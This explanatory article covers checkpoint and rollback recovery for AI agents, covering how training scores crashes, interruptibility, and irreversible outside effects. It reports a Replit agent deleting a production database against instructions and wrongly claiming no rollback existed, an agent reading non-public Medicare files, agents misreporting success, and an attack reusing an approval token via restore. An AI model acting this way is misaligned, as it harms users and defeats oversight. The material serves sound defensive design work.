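Zhuang and colleagues tested both options on MettleBench with GPT-5.4. When AgentRewind restored the files but kept the whole conversation, the agent solved 65.9% of tasks, not much better than the 62.2% it solved by continuing forward. When AgentRewind restored both the files and the conversation but left no note, the agent solved 51.2%, fewer than without rewinding. Erasing the agent's memory without a note therefore did more harm here than leaving it with a memory that contradicted the files. When AgentRewind restored both and added a note, the agent solved 87.8%.

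The worst variant, at 43.9%, rewound the conversation but not the files. Copilot CLI also lets users rewind only the conversation. A user who does this can tell the agent that the files have changed, but an automatic system would have to do so itself.

Planarian attaches a record to each checkpoint that describes the saved state and what happened in earlier attempts from that point. Restoring a checkpoint leaves this record intact, so the agent can read about a failed attempt after its effects have been undone. In tests with a Mario platform game, an agent that could retry from such checkpoints scored 15 times as much as one without them. The whole system added 1–3% to completion times in administration tasks.

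A short note can also contain claims that the restore has made false. The agent from the first example might note that the server needs a certain variable and that the server is running, but only the first claim is still true after a rollback to turn 19. Yu and colleagues therefore keep the goal, general facts about the environment, the milestones of past attempts and an explanation of the last failure, and leave out any description of the current state. The agent has to recheck any fact that depended on an action the restore has undone.

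This approach raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over other methods on three sets of long tasks. Yu and colleagues also prove that the best possible policy in their framework does at least as well as the best policy in several simpler frameworks. This holds because their framework includes the simpler policies as special cases, so the proof doesn't show that a language model will find the best policy.

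A note about a past error can be out of date or too broad. For example, "never kill a process" could stop the agent from doing its job, when "process 4127 is the harness, so do not kill it" is enough to prevent that one accident. A developer can read, correct or delete a note much more easily than a habit in the model's weights. But a new session starts without the note and may repeat the mistake unless someone adds the lesson to its instructions.

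## What a crash teaches an agent during training

A model can still learn something about crashing even when a restore saves nearly all of a crashed run's work. Reinforcement learning changes a model based on the scores of its runs, so what it learns depends on the score a crashed run gets and whether training uses that run.

### An ending as a state worth zero

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter show that, for an agent like AIXI, dying is equivalent to entering a state that it can never leave and that always gives zero reward. Such an agent therefore prefers to survive if it expects rewards and to die if it expects only penalties.

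Adding the same constant to every reward usually doesn't change what a reinforcement learner does over a fixed number of steps. It matters here because an agent that crashes still gets zero reward for the steps it misses. Suppose an agent has 20 steps left and expects 0.05 points from each, so it would give up one point by crashing. If the developer subtracts 0.1 from every reward, the agent expects −0.05 points from each step and would avoid losing one point by crashing.

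A coding agent in training often gets a single score at the end, such as 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else. If a crash scores 0, an agent that had a 90% chance of success loses 0.9 points on average, while one that had a 5% chance loses only 0.05. Training therefore gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid crashes when a run is going well, but almost none when the run is likely to fail anyway.

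More detailed rewards can change this. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) describes a reward that penalizes faulty tool calls and repeated text, and gives failed runs partial credit for finding the right files or passing some of the tests. If a crash scored zero under such a reward, a clumsy agent would avoid further penalties, but a competent one would lose its partial credit.

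Fabio Pardo and colleagues examined a related problem in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Developers often stop a training run after a fixed number of steps, even though the task could go on. If the learner treats this as a real ending, it gives the last state a future value of zero, which is wrong. Pardo and colleagues recommend treating the cut-off as a truncation. The learner then uses the target

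r + γ·V(s′),

where r is the last reward, V(s′) is the estimated value of the state in which the run stopped, and γ is the discount, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a real ending, the target is just r. If the limit is part of the task, they recommend telling the agent how much time it has left.

The same correction works for a run that ends because a server failed. If the agent had an estimated 70% chance of success when the server went down, the run counts as 0.7 instead of 0. If the agent caused the crash, the estimate has to come from the state after the fatal command, when the agent no longer has a working sandbox. An estimate from just before the command would make the crash appear to have no effect on the agent's chance of success.

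### Interruptions that an agent does not learn to avoid

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong asked in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) how people could repeatedly interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid interruption. In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, people stop the robot and bring it indoors. These interruptions reduce the reward from trips outside, so the robot may learn to stay inside.

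Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Q-learning, a standard method, updates its estimate for an action from the best action available at the next step. If a person forces a different action at that step, the update doesn't change. Orseau and Armstrong show that Q-learning can therefore learn the same behaviour as it would without interruptions, provided it still tries every action often enough. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action that actually came next, so forced actions distort its estimates. They also give a modified version of Sarsa that avoids this.

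The usual training of language-model agents resembles Sarsa in this respect. It scores complete runs as they happened, so an interruption that lowers the final score counts against the commands that came before it. If an engineer stops slow runs by hand and they all score zero, training discourages slowness along with everything else the agent did in those runs. Developers can avoid this by leaving runs that a person stopped out of training, which seems a sensible precaution if training on interruptions could affect how a model responds to shutdown.

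### Eight attempts at the same task

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common way to train such agents. The model attempts the same task several times, and each run i gets an advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

where Rᵢ is the run's score. Training makes the commands in a run with a positive advantage more likely and those in a run with a negative advantage less likely. Song, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGym II*, used groups of eight runs to train agents inside real harnesses, including Claude Code.

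Suppose four of eight runs solve the task and score 1, two finish with a wrong result and score 0, and two crash their own sandbox. The runs' advantages depend on how the developer treats the two crashes.

| Treatment of the two crashes | Solved | Failed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Masked and excluded from the mean | +0.71 | −1.41 | No update |
| Masked but counted as 0 in the mean | +1.00 | −1.00 | No update |
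| Restored, after which one succeeds and one fails | +0.77 | −1.29 | +0.77 and −1.29 |

In the first row, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so a crash has the same advantage as a wrong answer. Training discourages both equally, at least for the run as a whole.

The effect on each command also depends on the length of the run. The standard GRPO formula that Song and colleagues start from averages the update over the tokens in a run. If one run crashes after 1,000 tokens and another fails after 10,000, each token in the crashed run counts ten times as much, even though both runs have an advantage of −1. An early crash therefore changes the model's choices more than a late failure does. Some versions of GRPO remove this difference by giving every token the same weight.

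Masking means leaving a trajectory, or part of one, out of the calculation that updates the model. Masking crashed runs can still make crashing less likely, as the third row shows. The advantages of the six remaining runs add up to +2, so training makes their actions more likely overall. Since the probabilities of all possible commands must add up to 1, crashing becomes somewhat less likely. In the second row, the six runs' advantages add up to zero, so this effect disappears.

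Even then, masking is neutral only on average. Masking a crashed run has the same effect as giving it an advantage of zero, which is an average result. When a run is going badly, carrying on leads to a negative advantage, so training makes carrying on less likely and the alternatives, including crashing, more likely. A model that can recognise hopeless runs could therefore learn to crash when it is about to fail, even if no crashed run contributes to the update. Developers could look for this behaviour by checking whether crashes become more common on tasks the model rarely solves.

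### Credit for the command that caused the crash

In the last row of the table, one restored run has an advantage of +0.77. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training assigns credit, explains that GRPO gives every token in a run the same advantage, so the command that destroyed the sandbox also gets +0.77. For the same reason, when one wrong tool call early in a run makes it fail, training also lowers the probability of the dozens of correct calls that followed.

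The crash command has an advantage of +0.77 in the restored run that succeeded and −1.29 in the one that failed. Over many groups, training makes the crash more likely only if restored runs do better than the rest, and less likely if they do worse. If restores are perfect and add no overhead, restored runs succeed as often as the others and the effects should roughly cancel out.

A developer who doesn't want to rely on this can mask everything between the last checkpoint and the restore. Training code already masks tool results, since the model didn't write them, and it could mask a destructive command in the same way. Song and colleagues do something similar on a small scale. When OpenClaw, one of their harnesses, receives a malformed tool call, it prompts the model to try again. The rejected attempt stays in the log, but training discards it and keeps only the version the harness continued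 from.

If a restore also rolls back the conversation, the destructive command disappears from the run and the model chooses again from the same point. Suppose it runs the destructive command there 30% of the time. The supervisor restores the run after each crash until the model happens to choose something else. Training includes only that final choice, so the crashes provide no direct signal to reduce the 30%. The developer's system performs about 0.43 restores per run on average, and a user without a recovery layer gets an agent that still crashes 30% of the time.

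### What a restored crash still costs

When training uses a restored run, the crash may still lower the run's score because some time has been lost. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward that arrives five steps later is worth 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, of its original value. A five-step delay therefore reduces the value of the final reward by 4.9%, and a 20-step delay reduces it by 18.2%, whereas a crash that ends the run loses all of it.

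If a crash lowers the reward only slightly, training may not make an agent careful. Suppose the agent has to stop a hung server. It can run `pkill node` immediately, which also kills its harness 30% of the time, or take two extra steps to find the right process, which lowers the reward by about 2%. If a restored crash lowers the reward by 4.9%, the careless command lowers it by only 1.5% on average, so training reinforces that command. If a crash ended the run, the average loss would be 30%, and training would reinforce checking first. In this example, recovery removes a lesson about self-protection and also teaches the agent to use a command that it should avoid on a machine without checkpoints.

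Many training systems don't discount later rewards. Song and colleagues set the discount factor to 1 in their version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method that trains a second model, called a critic, to estimate how well a run is going. Without a discount, lost steps don't by themselves reduce the agent's total reward, and neither do the two steps spent on checking.

When training has a turn limit, a crash that loses only a few turns can still lose a run its entire reward. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 100 turns in training and gave no reward to a run that reached a turn or token limit without submitting an answer. Under that rule, an agent that would have finished on turn 97 gets no reward if it loses five turns to a crash. If a tenth of successful runs finish in the last five turns, a crash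 that loses five turns would make an otherwise successful run fail 10% of the time.

This would seldom have mattered in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Their two trained models averaged 7 and 10 turns in later tests, far below the limit. Longer tasks leave less room, and Zhang cites a SWE-bench set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns. A developer can roll the turn count back with the rest of the run so that a restore doesn't use up any turns, but the restore would still count towards a limit on total running time.

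Dividing by the standard deviation can also make a small loss count as much as a large one. Suppose all eight runs in a group solve the task. Seven take the same number of steps, while one crashes, loses five steps and scores 4.9% less. The crashed run's advantage is −2.65, and each of the others gets +0.38. If the crash had ended that run with a score of 0, the advantages would be the same, because the standard deviation is proportional to the loss and dividing by it cancels out the loss's size.

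In the earlier group, where some runs failed, the same five-step loss would have little effect. A run that recovers and succeeds gets +0.69, and one that succeeds without crashing gets +0.79. The same restored crash can therefore score like a serious mistake on an easy task and like a good performance on a hard one. Runs on easy tasks also differ in length for other reasons, which would hide some of the loss. But developers who want recovery to remove the pressure can't assume that a small penalty for lost time will have a small effect.

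A critic, which estimates the chance of success, can bring the penalty for a crash closer to the harm it did. If the estimate falls from 0.90 before the command to 0.85 after the restore, training can assign the difference of −0.05 to the command itself. The KwaiKAT Team chose PPO partly because it can penalise single bad actions without penalising the whole run. Song and colleagues' PPO can't do this in the same way because it compares the final score with the estimate before each command. A crash command in a run that later succeeds therefore has an advantage of 1 − 0.90, or +0.10. The result also depends on how well the critic recognises a damaged sandbox.

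### What training systems do with broken runs

The developers of these systems mostly treat crashes as an engineering problem. They write their rules to keep bad data out of training, and any change in the agent's caution is a side effect.

If a run's sandbox fails explicitly, for example with a connection error or a failure to start, Song and colleagues leave the run out of both the update and the group's mean, as in the second row of the table. They stop runs that reach a time limit, but don't say how they score them. They also discard runs whose record of model calls splits into too many branches, since this usually means the model or harness has been repeating failed attempts.

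These rules assume that sandbox failures have nothing to do with the model. But Song and colleagues run the harness inside the sandbox, together with the task's files, so an agent with a shell might be able to break the harness or the sandbox itself. If it killed only the harness, the sandbox could still respond, and the grader might score the unfinished work as a failure. If it damaged the sandbox enough to make connections fail, the run would be discarded, so more severe damage could have less effect on training.

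In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs and tests rather than to act as agents. A supervisor script checks their sandbox service every 30 seconds and restarts it if something is wrong. If an execution fails, the system retries after 60 seconds, up to five times. Samples that still don't respond score zero.

Wang and colleagues call this zero neutral because all the samples in the group get the same score. Each score then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. This reasoning holds if the whole group fails together. If seven programs pass and only the eighth fails to respond, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65, even if the sandbox caused the failure. The shared score also means that if one faulty program crashed execution for the whole group, the seven good programs would lose their reward and the faulty one would escape a penalty.

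When training an earlier version of KAT-Coder often crashed or progressed slowly, the KwaiKAT Team first blamed the learning algorithm. It then audited a sample of early runs and found that about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. In the worst cases, a single fault left the next 40 or so steps without any output.

Two faults accounted for much of the damage. The disks that held the sandbox images were about 95% full, and the constant clean-up slowed some sandboxes until they timed out, which spoiled 6–7% of runs. Wrong environment variables caused the grader to misjudge another 6–7% of samples, so correct work could score as a failure. After repairs, the overall error rate fell below 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often.

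A fault in one run also affects the others in its group, because it changes the mean. If 16% of runs have a fault and the faults are independent, about 75% of groups of eight contain at least one. At 2%, about 15% do. The KwaiKAT Team didn't train in such groups, but developers who use GRPO do, so they have good reason to discard broken runs. An agent that crashes its own sandbox may also benefit from this rule, though developers adopted it to protect the other runs in the group.

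### A memory error that was not part of the task

Even rare faults affect many runs when the runs are long. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) injected faults with a probability of 0.5% into an existing training set-up for agents. The faults affected about 9% of trajectories, and the model's results on validation tasks visibly changed. At 0.5% per step, a run of about 19 steps has a 9% chance of a fault, and a run of 100 steps has a 39% chance.

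If every faulty run scores zero, training puts long runs at a disadvantage regardless of what the agent does in them. Masking those runs removes the false penalty but also removes many of the longest runs, so the model gets less practice on the tasks that need them. Restoring the runs avoids the false penalty and preserves that practice.

A run can continue after a fault. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the model received an injected out-of-memory error. The error looked like any other result, and the model treated it as a problem with the task. It changed its next action to deal with memory and didn't find the real bug. If such a run scores zero, training discourages a reasonable response to a false message. If the run succeeds anyway, training encourages the model to look for memory problems that don't exist.

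Belayer, the recovery system built by Zhou and colleagues, returns the sandbox and the conversation to the same earlier point, and the model then generates new commands. This removes the error message and its effects. When Zhou and colleagues made 1% of steps fail, restarting each broken run from the beginning added an average of 48.7% to the time needed, while Belayer added 1.5%. Belayer is meant to make training faster and cleaner, but it also prevents the model from learning from the crash.

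Deployed agents will meet real faults, so removing every fault from training has a disadvantage. The KwaiKAT Team deliberately added faults (missing packages, failed commands and cut-off output) to some of its training data so that the model would learn to keep looking for the cause. A developer can combine the two approaches by planning some faults and removing accidental ones. Because the developer knows the cause of each planned fault, they can make sure the task is still solvable and the grader works.

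### Finding out who caused a crash

To mask infrastructure failures without masking self-inflicted ones, the developer has to know what caused each crash. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by injecting the faults themselves. A real log may show only that the container stopped responding. The agent could have killed the harness, the host could have failed, or a program the agent started could have used up the memory of a machine that was already nearly full.

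If the developer blames the agent for a server failure, training discourages harmless commands and long runs, and if the developer blames the server for the agent's mistake, the agent isn't corrected. With 16% of runs affected by sandbox faults, as in the KwaiKAT Team's audit, scoring every crash as zero would add a lot of noise. At 2%, it would do much less harm. Reliable infrastructure therefore makes it easier both to teach an agent caution and to recover from its mistakes.

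In simple cases, logs can show whether the agent caused a crash. If a command named the harness's process and the process ended a moment later, the agent almost certainly killed it. If sandboxes from many unrelated tasks failed at once on the same server, the server is the more likely cause. The cause is harder to identify when there is a delay. For example, an agent might fill the disk at turn 10 and crash at turn 25, when a harmless command tries to write one more file.

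Zhang proves that a text log may not be enough even in principle. In his example, a hidden condition is either 0 or 1, the agent's action always matches it, and the reward is always 1. Nobody sees what the other action would have led to. The same log could come from a world where the action raises the reward by one half on average or from one where it lowers the reward by one half on average. Collecting more logs of the same kind wouldn't show which world the agent is in.

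Zhang also shows that restoring the state can solve the problem. The developer returns to the moment before an action, runs that action, and returns again to run an alternative. If everything relevant is the same both times, the average difference in reward measures the effect of the action. Checkpoints can therefore help a developer to identify the command that caused a crash:

1. Restore the sandbox to the last checkpoint before the crash and run the suspected command again. If random faults occur in 0.5% of steps, a second crash is about 200 times as likely when the command always causes a crash as when the first crash was random.
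2. Restore it again and run a harmless command instead. If the sandbox crashes anyway, the cause is probably earlier damage or a fault that is still present.
3. If earlier damage seems likely, repeat the test from older checkpoints until the sandbox survives.

This takes a few restores per crash, so it may be less wasteful than discarding the run. But it works only if the restore brings back whatever caused the crash. A restore will usually bring back a full disk inside the sandbox, but it won't bring back heavy load from other users of the same server. Zhang recommends repeating identical tests to measure how much the results vary on their own. If a command crashes the sandbox only one time in ten, the developer would need many repetitions and might reasonably leave the run out.

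### Which designs discourage self-damage

The table shows the likely effects of different designs when the agent causes the crash and the developer adds no separate penalty.

| Design | Likely effect on self-damage |
|---|---|
| The crash ends the run with a score of 0 | Discourages it, mostly in runs that would have succeeded |
| Training masks the crash and excludes it from the mean | Neutral on average, but may favour crashes in hopeless runs |
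| Training masks the crash but counts it as 0 in the mean | Discourages it mildly |
| The restore also rolls back the conversation, turns and time | Close to neutral, so existing habits remain |
| The restore keeps the command in the run, and lost time lowers the score | Discourages it by an amount that depends on the group |
| The restore keeps the command in the run, and lost time costs nothing | Neutral, or rewards carelessness where careless commands work better |

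Advocates of recovery who want to remove the pressure should therefore prefer to roll back the conversation, turns and time along with the sandbox. However, if reckless commands save steps and all their damage disappears, training may favour them for being quick. Limiting the number of restores per run would reduce this advantage, but crashes would again put an agent at a disadvantage once it had used up its restores.

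Advocates of trained caution can use the same restores. They could let the run continue, mask the time lost, and give the destructive command a fixed penalty. The penalty would have to apply to that command alone and be added after rewards are divided by the group's standard deviation, since the division could otherwise cancel out its size. It could also be the same for killing the harness as for killing any other program without permission, so that the agent's own runtime has no special status. Trainers would need to identify reliably which crashes the agent caused, because penalizing it for a server failure would teach it nothing useful.

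None of the four training systems described here is reported to treat crashes caused by the agent separately, so it is hard to say how much pressure current models have been under to avoid causing them. Developers could find out by counting these crashes throughout training, on test tasks with fixed difficulty and no restores. If the count falls under a design meant to be neutral, training is still pushing the model to avoid crashes. If it rises, the model is learning to rely on a recovery layer that some of its users won't have.

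## Effects that a restore cannot reach

A restore returns everything inside the recovery boundary to an earlier state and leaves everything outside it unchanged. If an agent sends an email at turn 12 and a supervisor restores the run to turn 10, the recipient still has the email, but the agent no longer remembers sending it.

### The output commit problem

Distributed systems engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Suppose one program sends a message to another, crashes, and is restored to a checkpoint from before the message. The receiver now holds a message that the sender's state has no record of sending. A recovery system can repair this by rolling back the receiver too.

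Restoring a system doesn't undo the effects of what it has already sent to the outside world. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, gives the examples of a printer, which can't take back a printed character, and a cash machine, which can't recover the money it has paid out. This creates the output commit problem: before a system sends anything outside, it has to ensure that it can recover the state it is sending from, whatever fails later.

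In the mid-1980s, Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini proposed delaying such messages. In their patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, programs log their incoming messages to permanent storage and track which earlier messages each new one depends on. A message to a printer waits until the logs contain everything it depends on. If it depends on the sixth message that another program received, and that program has logged only five, it waits for the sixth to be logged. After a crash, each program replays its log and returns to the state in which it sent the output.

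The method assumes that a program given the same inputs from the same state will do the same thing. A language model often won't, but a harness can store the model's replies and reuse them, as the checkpointing system Crab does. If an agent has deleted its own tools, however, replaying its old replies would delete them again. The restored agent needs to choose differently, and its new run may then no longer match what the old one sent.

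### Four kinds of effect

*POLAR* (2026) summarises the strict definition used in research on automated planning, under which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state from before it. A refund does not reverse a charge in this sense, because the account's history now contains both, where it used to contain neither. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's context, which a developer can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the world, which can be rolled back only in part.

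For someone designing a recovery layer, it helps to sort effects by what could reverse them.

| Effect | Example | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Restorable inside the boundary | The agent deletes Git from its sandbox | A restore of the sandbox |
| Restorable by another system | The agent deletes a company's customer records | The database's own backup, minus any later changes |
| Compensable | The agent charges a customer twice | A refund, which leaves both charges on record |
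| Irreversible | The agent reads or forwards a confidential file | Nothing |

The same command can have reversible or irreversible effects, depending on what people have set up beforehand. When GPT-5.6 deleted Codex users' files, those with backups could restore them, but the others may have lost them permanently. An agent that can also delete the backups can make a recoverable loss permanent.

### A database that could be restored after all

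In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. The agent deleted the application's live production database. According to Fortune (2025), it did so during a freeze meant to prevent such changes, and it admitted to running commands without authorization.

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent said a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, according to his posts quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He later found that the rollback worked.

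Lemkin's posts are the main evidence for both the agent's claim and the successful rollback, and Replit had not commented when The Register published its report. But according to Replit's quick-start guide, quoted in The Stack, a rollback also reverted "any database changes", which supports his account. The agent was therefore wrong about how its own platform was supposed to work.

Replit's current rules more clearly exclude the production database from a rollback. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback leaves databases unchanged by default. Users can choose to include the development database, but they have to restore the production database separately, to a moment they choose. Replit's *Data recovery* says Core plan subscribers can go back up to seven days. After a similar deletion, a user who rolled back only the project would get the old code with a damaged database,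 and a Core subscriber who noticed the loss after eight days might not get the data back at all.

An agent that wrongly thinks a loss is permanent may lead its user to give up on data that still exists. Wrongly believing that a backup exists is worse, because the agent then has less reason to hesitate before deleting the original. Developers can reduce both risks by telling the agent what each restore covers.

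### Files that an agent should not have read

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes an email to the agency responsible, in which OpenAI said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted anything.

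People disagree about whether this was a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that the portal's archived code directed visitors to an address that required no login. The answer doesn't affect recovery. Somebody can delete the test file, but reading the other files didn't change them, so there is no earlier state to restore. The agency can make the information secret again only by finding and deleting every copy before anyone uses it.

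Reading data also leaves its owner little to notice. OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days after the event, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. It had found the case by reviewing records of past evaluation and training runs. If a recovery layer had rolled back the agent's conversation and deleted the undone part, OpenAI might have found nothing. The layer should therefore keep the full history of every undone run somewhere the agent can't change it, even if the restored agent never sees it.

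### A $500 transfer that happens twice

A restore can also cause new harm. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe an agent whose user asks it to transfer $500 to Bob:

1. The agent makes up a random reference number and sends the transfer. The bank uses such numbers to recognise repeated requests.
2. The bank pays Bob $500.
3. The agent asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt. The service returns a malformed reply, which crashes the agent.
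4. The agent's framework, the software it is built on, automatically restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer.
5. The agent has no record of having paid, so it prepares the transfer again and makes up a new reference number.
6. The bank finds no earlier request with that number and pays Bob another $500.

Each transfer looks legitimate in the bank's records. If a conventional program had sent the requests, the bank would probably have recognised the repeat and not paid again, because a retry usually sends the same request with the same number. A language model writes its request again after each restore, and the text can differ. Small rounding differences in the hardware can change it even when the model is set to always pick the most likely next word.

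If Bob's service crashes the agent every time, every restore leads to another payment. A supervisor that allows ten restarts could let the agent pay eleven times, for a total of $5,500. A restart limit that seems cautious for a crashing server can be much too high for an agent that handles money.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code running Qwen3-32B, an open model, and a simulated bank. All ten runs with a restore produced duplicate payments, compared with none of the ten runs without one. With so few runs, the true rate could be as low as about 74% with a restore and as high as about 26% without one, but the difference is still clear. The test used one model and let it choose the reference number, so the results can't be used to estimate how often restores cause duplicates in systems where the harness chooses the number. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes a separate demonstration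 in which a restore leads to a second payment under a single approval.

A restore can also bring back permissions. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data and the agent receives a single-use token. The agent deletes the data, and a dishonest employee then restores the agent to the moment after the approval. The agent has the token again and doesn't remember using it, so the employee can direct it to delete another customer's data. This attack worked in both of Zheng and colleagues' attempts when the server checked only that the token was genuine, but failed every time when the server also kept a list of used tokens.

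They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found at least 45 reports of such problems, with some in every framework. CrewAI users, for example, reported emails sent a second time. Some reports don't involve a restore and instead concern tools that run twice after a user approves them, or incoming messages processed twice. The survey therefore shows that agents often repeat actions by accident, but not how often restores are the cause. None of the 12 frameworks ensures that each tool call takes effect exactly once.

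Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the log. If a call repeats an earlier one with only a new reference number, ACRFence would return the stored result without making another payment. If the call differs in substance, for example by naming a new recipient, ACRFence would block it until someone explicitly starts a separate branch of the run. It would also warn an agent that was about to reuse a spent token.

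Zheng and colleagues did not implement ACRFence, so nobody knows how well it would work. They acknowledge that the model that compares calls could misjudge them or be deceived. ACRFence would also have trouble with intentional repeats. If a user wants to pay Bob $500 twice, the second transfer looks just like an accidental repeat.

These cases weaken the claim that recovery removes the practical need for caution. A restore may take only seconds, but if the agent acted on the outside world after the checkpoint, it may repeat some of those actions. A developer can't determine the effects of that repetition from the state of the sandbox.

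### Identifiers that survive a retry

The simplest protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same whenever the agent retries a request. The service carries out the request for each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how much such keys help by counting the actions that took effect more than once. Over 25,930 runs, agents using nine models made payments, sent messages and started deployments through simulated services that sometimes failed. When a request had gone through but its confirmation was lost, the best models checked before retrying and repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs. But when the request was still on its way, a check found nothing, and the same models repeated the action in 56% of runs.

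Better checking can't fully solve this, as Li proves. Suppose a request gets no answer. It may be lost, or the service may still carry it out after a delay δ. Let λ be the time before a completed action shows up in a search, and let T be the longest the agent takes to finish the task if the request was lost. To finish in that case, the agent has to send the request again within T. If

δ > T + λ,

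then everything it sees before resending is the same in both cases, so it also resends when the first request is merely late. For example, if an agent always resends within 10 minutes and completed actions take 2 minutes to appear, it will duplicate any request that is delayed by more than 12 minutes. Waiting longer is safe only if somebody knows the longest possible delay.

With keys available for every action, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In every remaining case, the agent had sent its first request without a key or changed the key when it retried. When a program outside the model attached the keys, 99% of runs completed the task with no duplicates. Agents were poor at noticing duplicates and reported success in 90% of the runs that contained one.

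Li's agents could still read their own failed requests, so they could reuse the same key. A restored agent can't do that if its checkpoint is older than the request. The harness should therefore create the key and store it outside the state that a restore changes. A key based on the recipient and amount would block a second payment to Bob that the user intended, while one based on the position in the run may change if the restored agent takes a different route. Tying the key to the user's instruction avoids both problems, provided the harness can identify where one instruction ends and the next begins.

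An idempotency key prevents a duplicate payment, but it doesn't help if the first payment went to the wrong person. Many services also don't accept these keys, and agent developers often can't change that.

### Replaying results from a log

A harness can also record every completed action with its result. After a crash, the program runs again from the start, but each action in the log returns its stored result instead of happening again. *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency* (van Dongen, 2026) gives the example of a tool that calls an outside service, sends an email and writes to a database. If the tool crashes after sending the email, restoring an ordinary checkpoint from before the tool started causes it to send the email again. With a log of each step, the program continues with the database write. Van Dongen works for Restate, which makes software of this kind.

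The log has a small gap. If the agent crashes after the bank has paid but before the harness has recorded the payment, the harness will send it again. If the harness records the payment beforehand instead, a crash could leave an entry for a payment that never happened. *Agent libOS* (2026) concludes from a review of such systems that outside effects need further mechanisms, such as stable identifiers, in addition to a log or a local transaction. Replay also assumes that the restored agent is meant to repeat its earlier actions, which is not the case when someone has restored it to correct a mistake.

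### Compensation and delayed sending

When an agent has taken a wrong step outside the boundary, it can sometimes take another to make up for it. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed organising long database jobs this way, and called such a job a saga. Every step Tᵢ has a compensating step Cᵢ. If the job fails after step k, the system runs

Cₖ, Cₖ₋₁, …, C₁.

If an agent books a flight and then a hotel but can't get a visa appointment, it would cancel the hotel and then the flight. *POLAR* lists two systems that apply this approach to language models. SagaLLM writes the compensating steps when it plans the job, and STRATUS has a separate agent that undoes actions using a list of those already taken.

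Compensation corrects the balance but doesn't erase the original action. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it, since the customer was still charged and may have missed another payment in the meantime. The compensating step can also fail, or a restored agent might repeat it. The system can compensate only for steps it knows about, so its log of those steps has to survive the restore. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found only 27 with any rollback mechanism. It recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, so that someone who later finds a false record can trace what the agent did because of it.

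A harness can delay some effects until the task has passed its checks. For example, it can queue outgoing emails and discard them if the run fails first. *Cordon* (2026) uses such staged commits. It relies on restoring for local file changes, but holds each message or network request until a decision to release it. Strom and Yemini's patent already describes a more ambitious version, in which an outside database processes a request immediately but waits for a final signal before making the result permanent or dropping it.

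Staging, in which the harness holds outgoing messages until the checks at the end of the task are done, doesn't work when the agent needs an answer before it can continue. The agent can write an email and go on with something else, but it can't compare flight prices without sending a search, and every search gives the recipient some information. Staging also relies on the final checks to catch any mistakes, because the harness can't take back an email once it has released it.

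### Asking a person before an irreversible step

For the steps that remain, a developer can require a person's approval, which has to be enforced outside the model. Lemkin had told the Replit agent not to proceed without permission, and it went ahead anyway. A harness that withholds the database password until someone approves can stop the command. The approval also has to cover one particular action and expire on a server that the restore doesn't affect. Otherwise a restored agent can use it again, as the token experiment shows.

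A person who has to approve every command will soon stop reading them, so somebody has to decide which steps need approval. Toolmakers can label their tools. In Li's simulation, the labels show whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy data, and how to compensate for its effects. *POLAR* puts a similar check in a program around the agent. The program compares planned tool calls with the information it has about the current state, but it doesn't simulate everything the calls would change.

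Labels work well for a tool that does one thing, such as issuing a refund, but not for a shell or a browser, since `curl` can fetch a weather forecast or place an order. The Medicare agent was looking up statistics on a public website, and few developers would have marked that as needing approval. In such cases, only the model may have enough context to detect that the next action differs from the last twenty.

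### What is left for trained caution

The agent therefore has to recognise that an action is irreversible before it acts, and treat it differently. Suppose an agent is 95% sure it has found the right customer record to delete, and a mistake would do 100 units of harm. Deleting the record without asking has an expected harm of 0.05 × 100 = 5. If interrupting the user to ask does 1 unit of harm, the agent should ask. If a backup would repair the mistake 99% of the time, leaving only 2 units of harm, the expected harm falls to 0.05 × (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100), or about 0.15, and the agent should delete the record without asking. Recovery justifies acting without asking more often, as long as the agent knows which actions the recovery covers.

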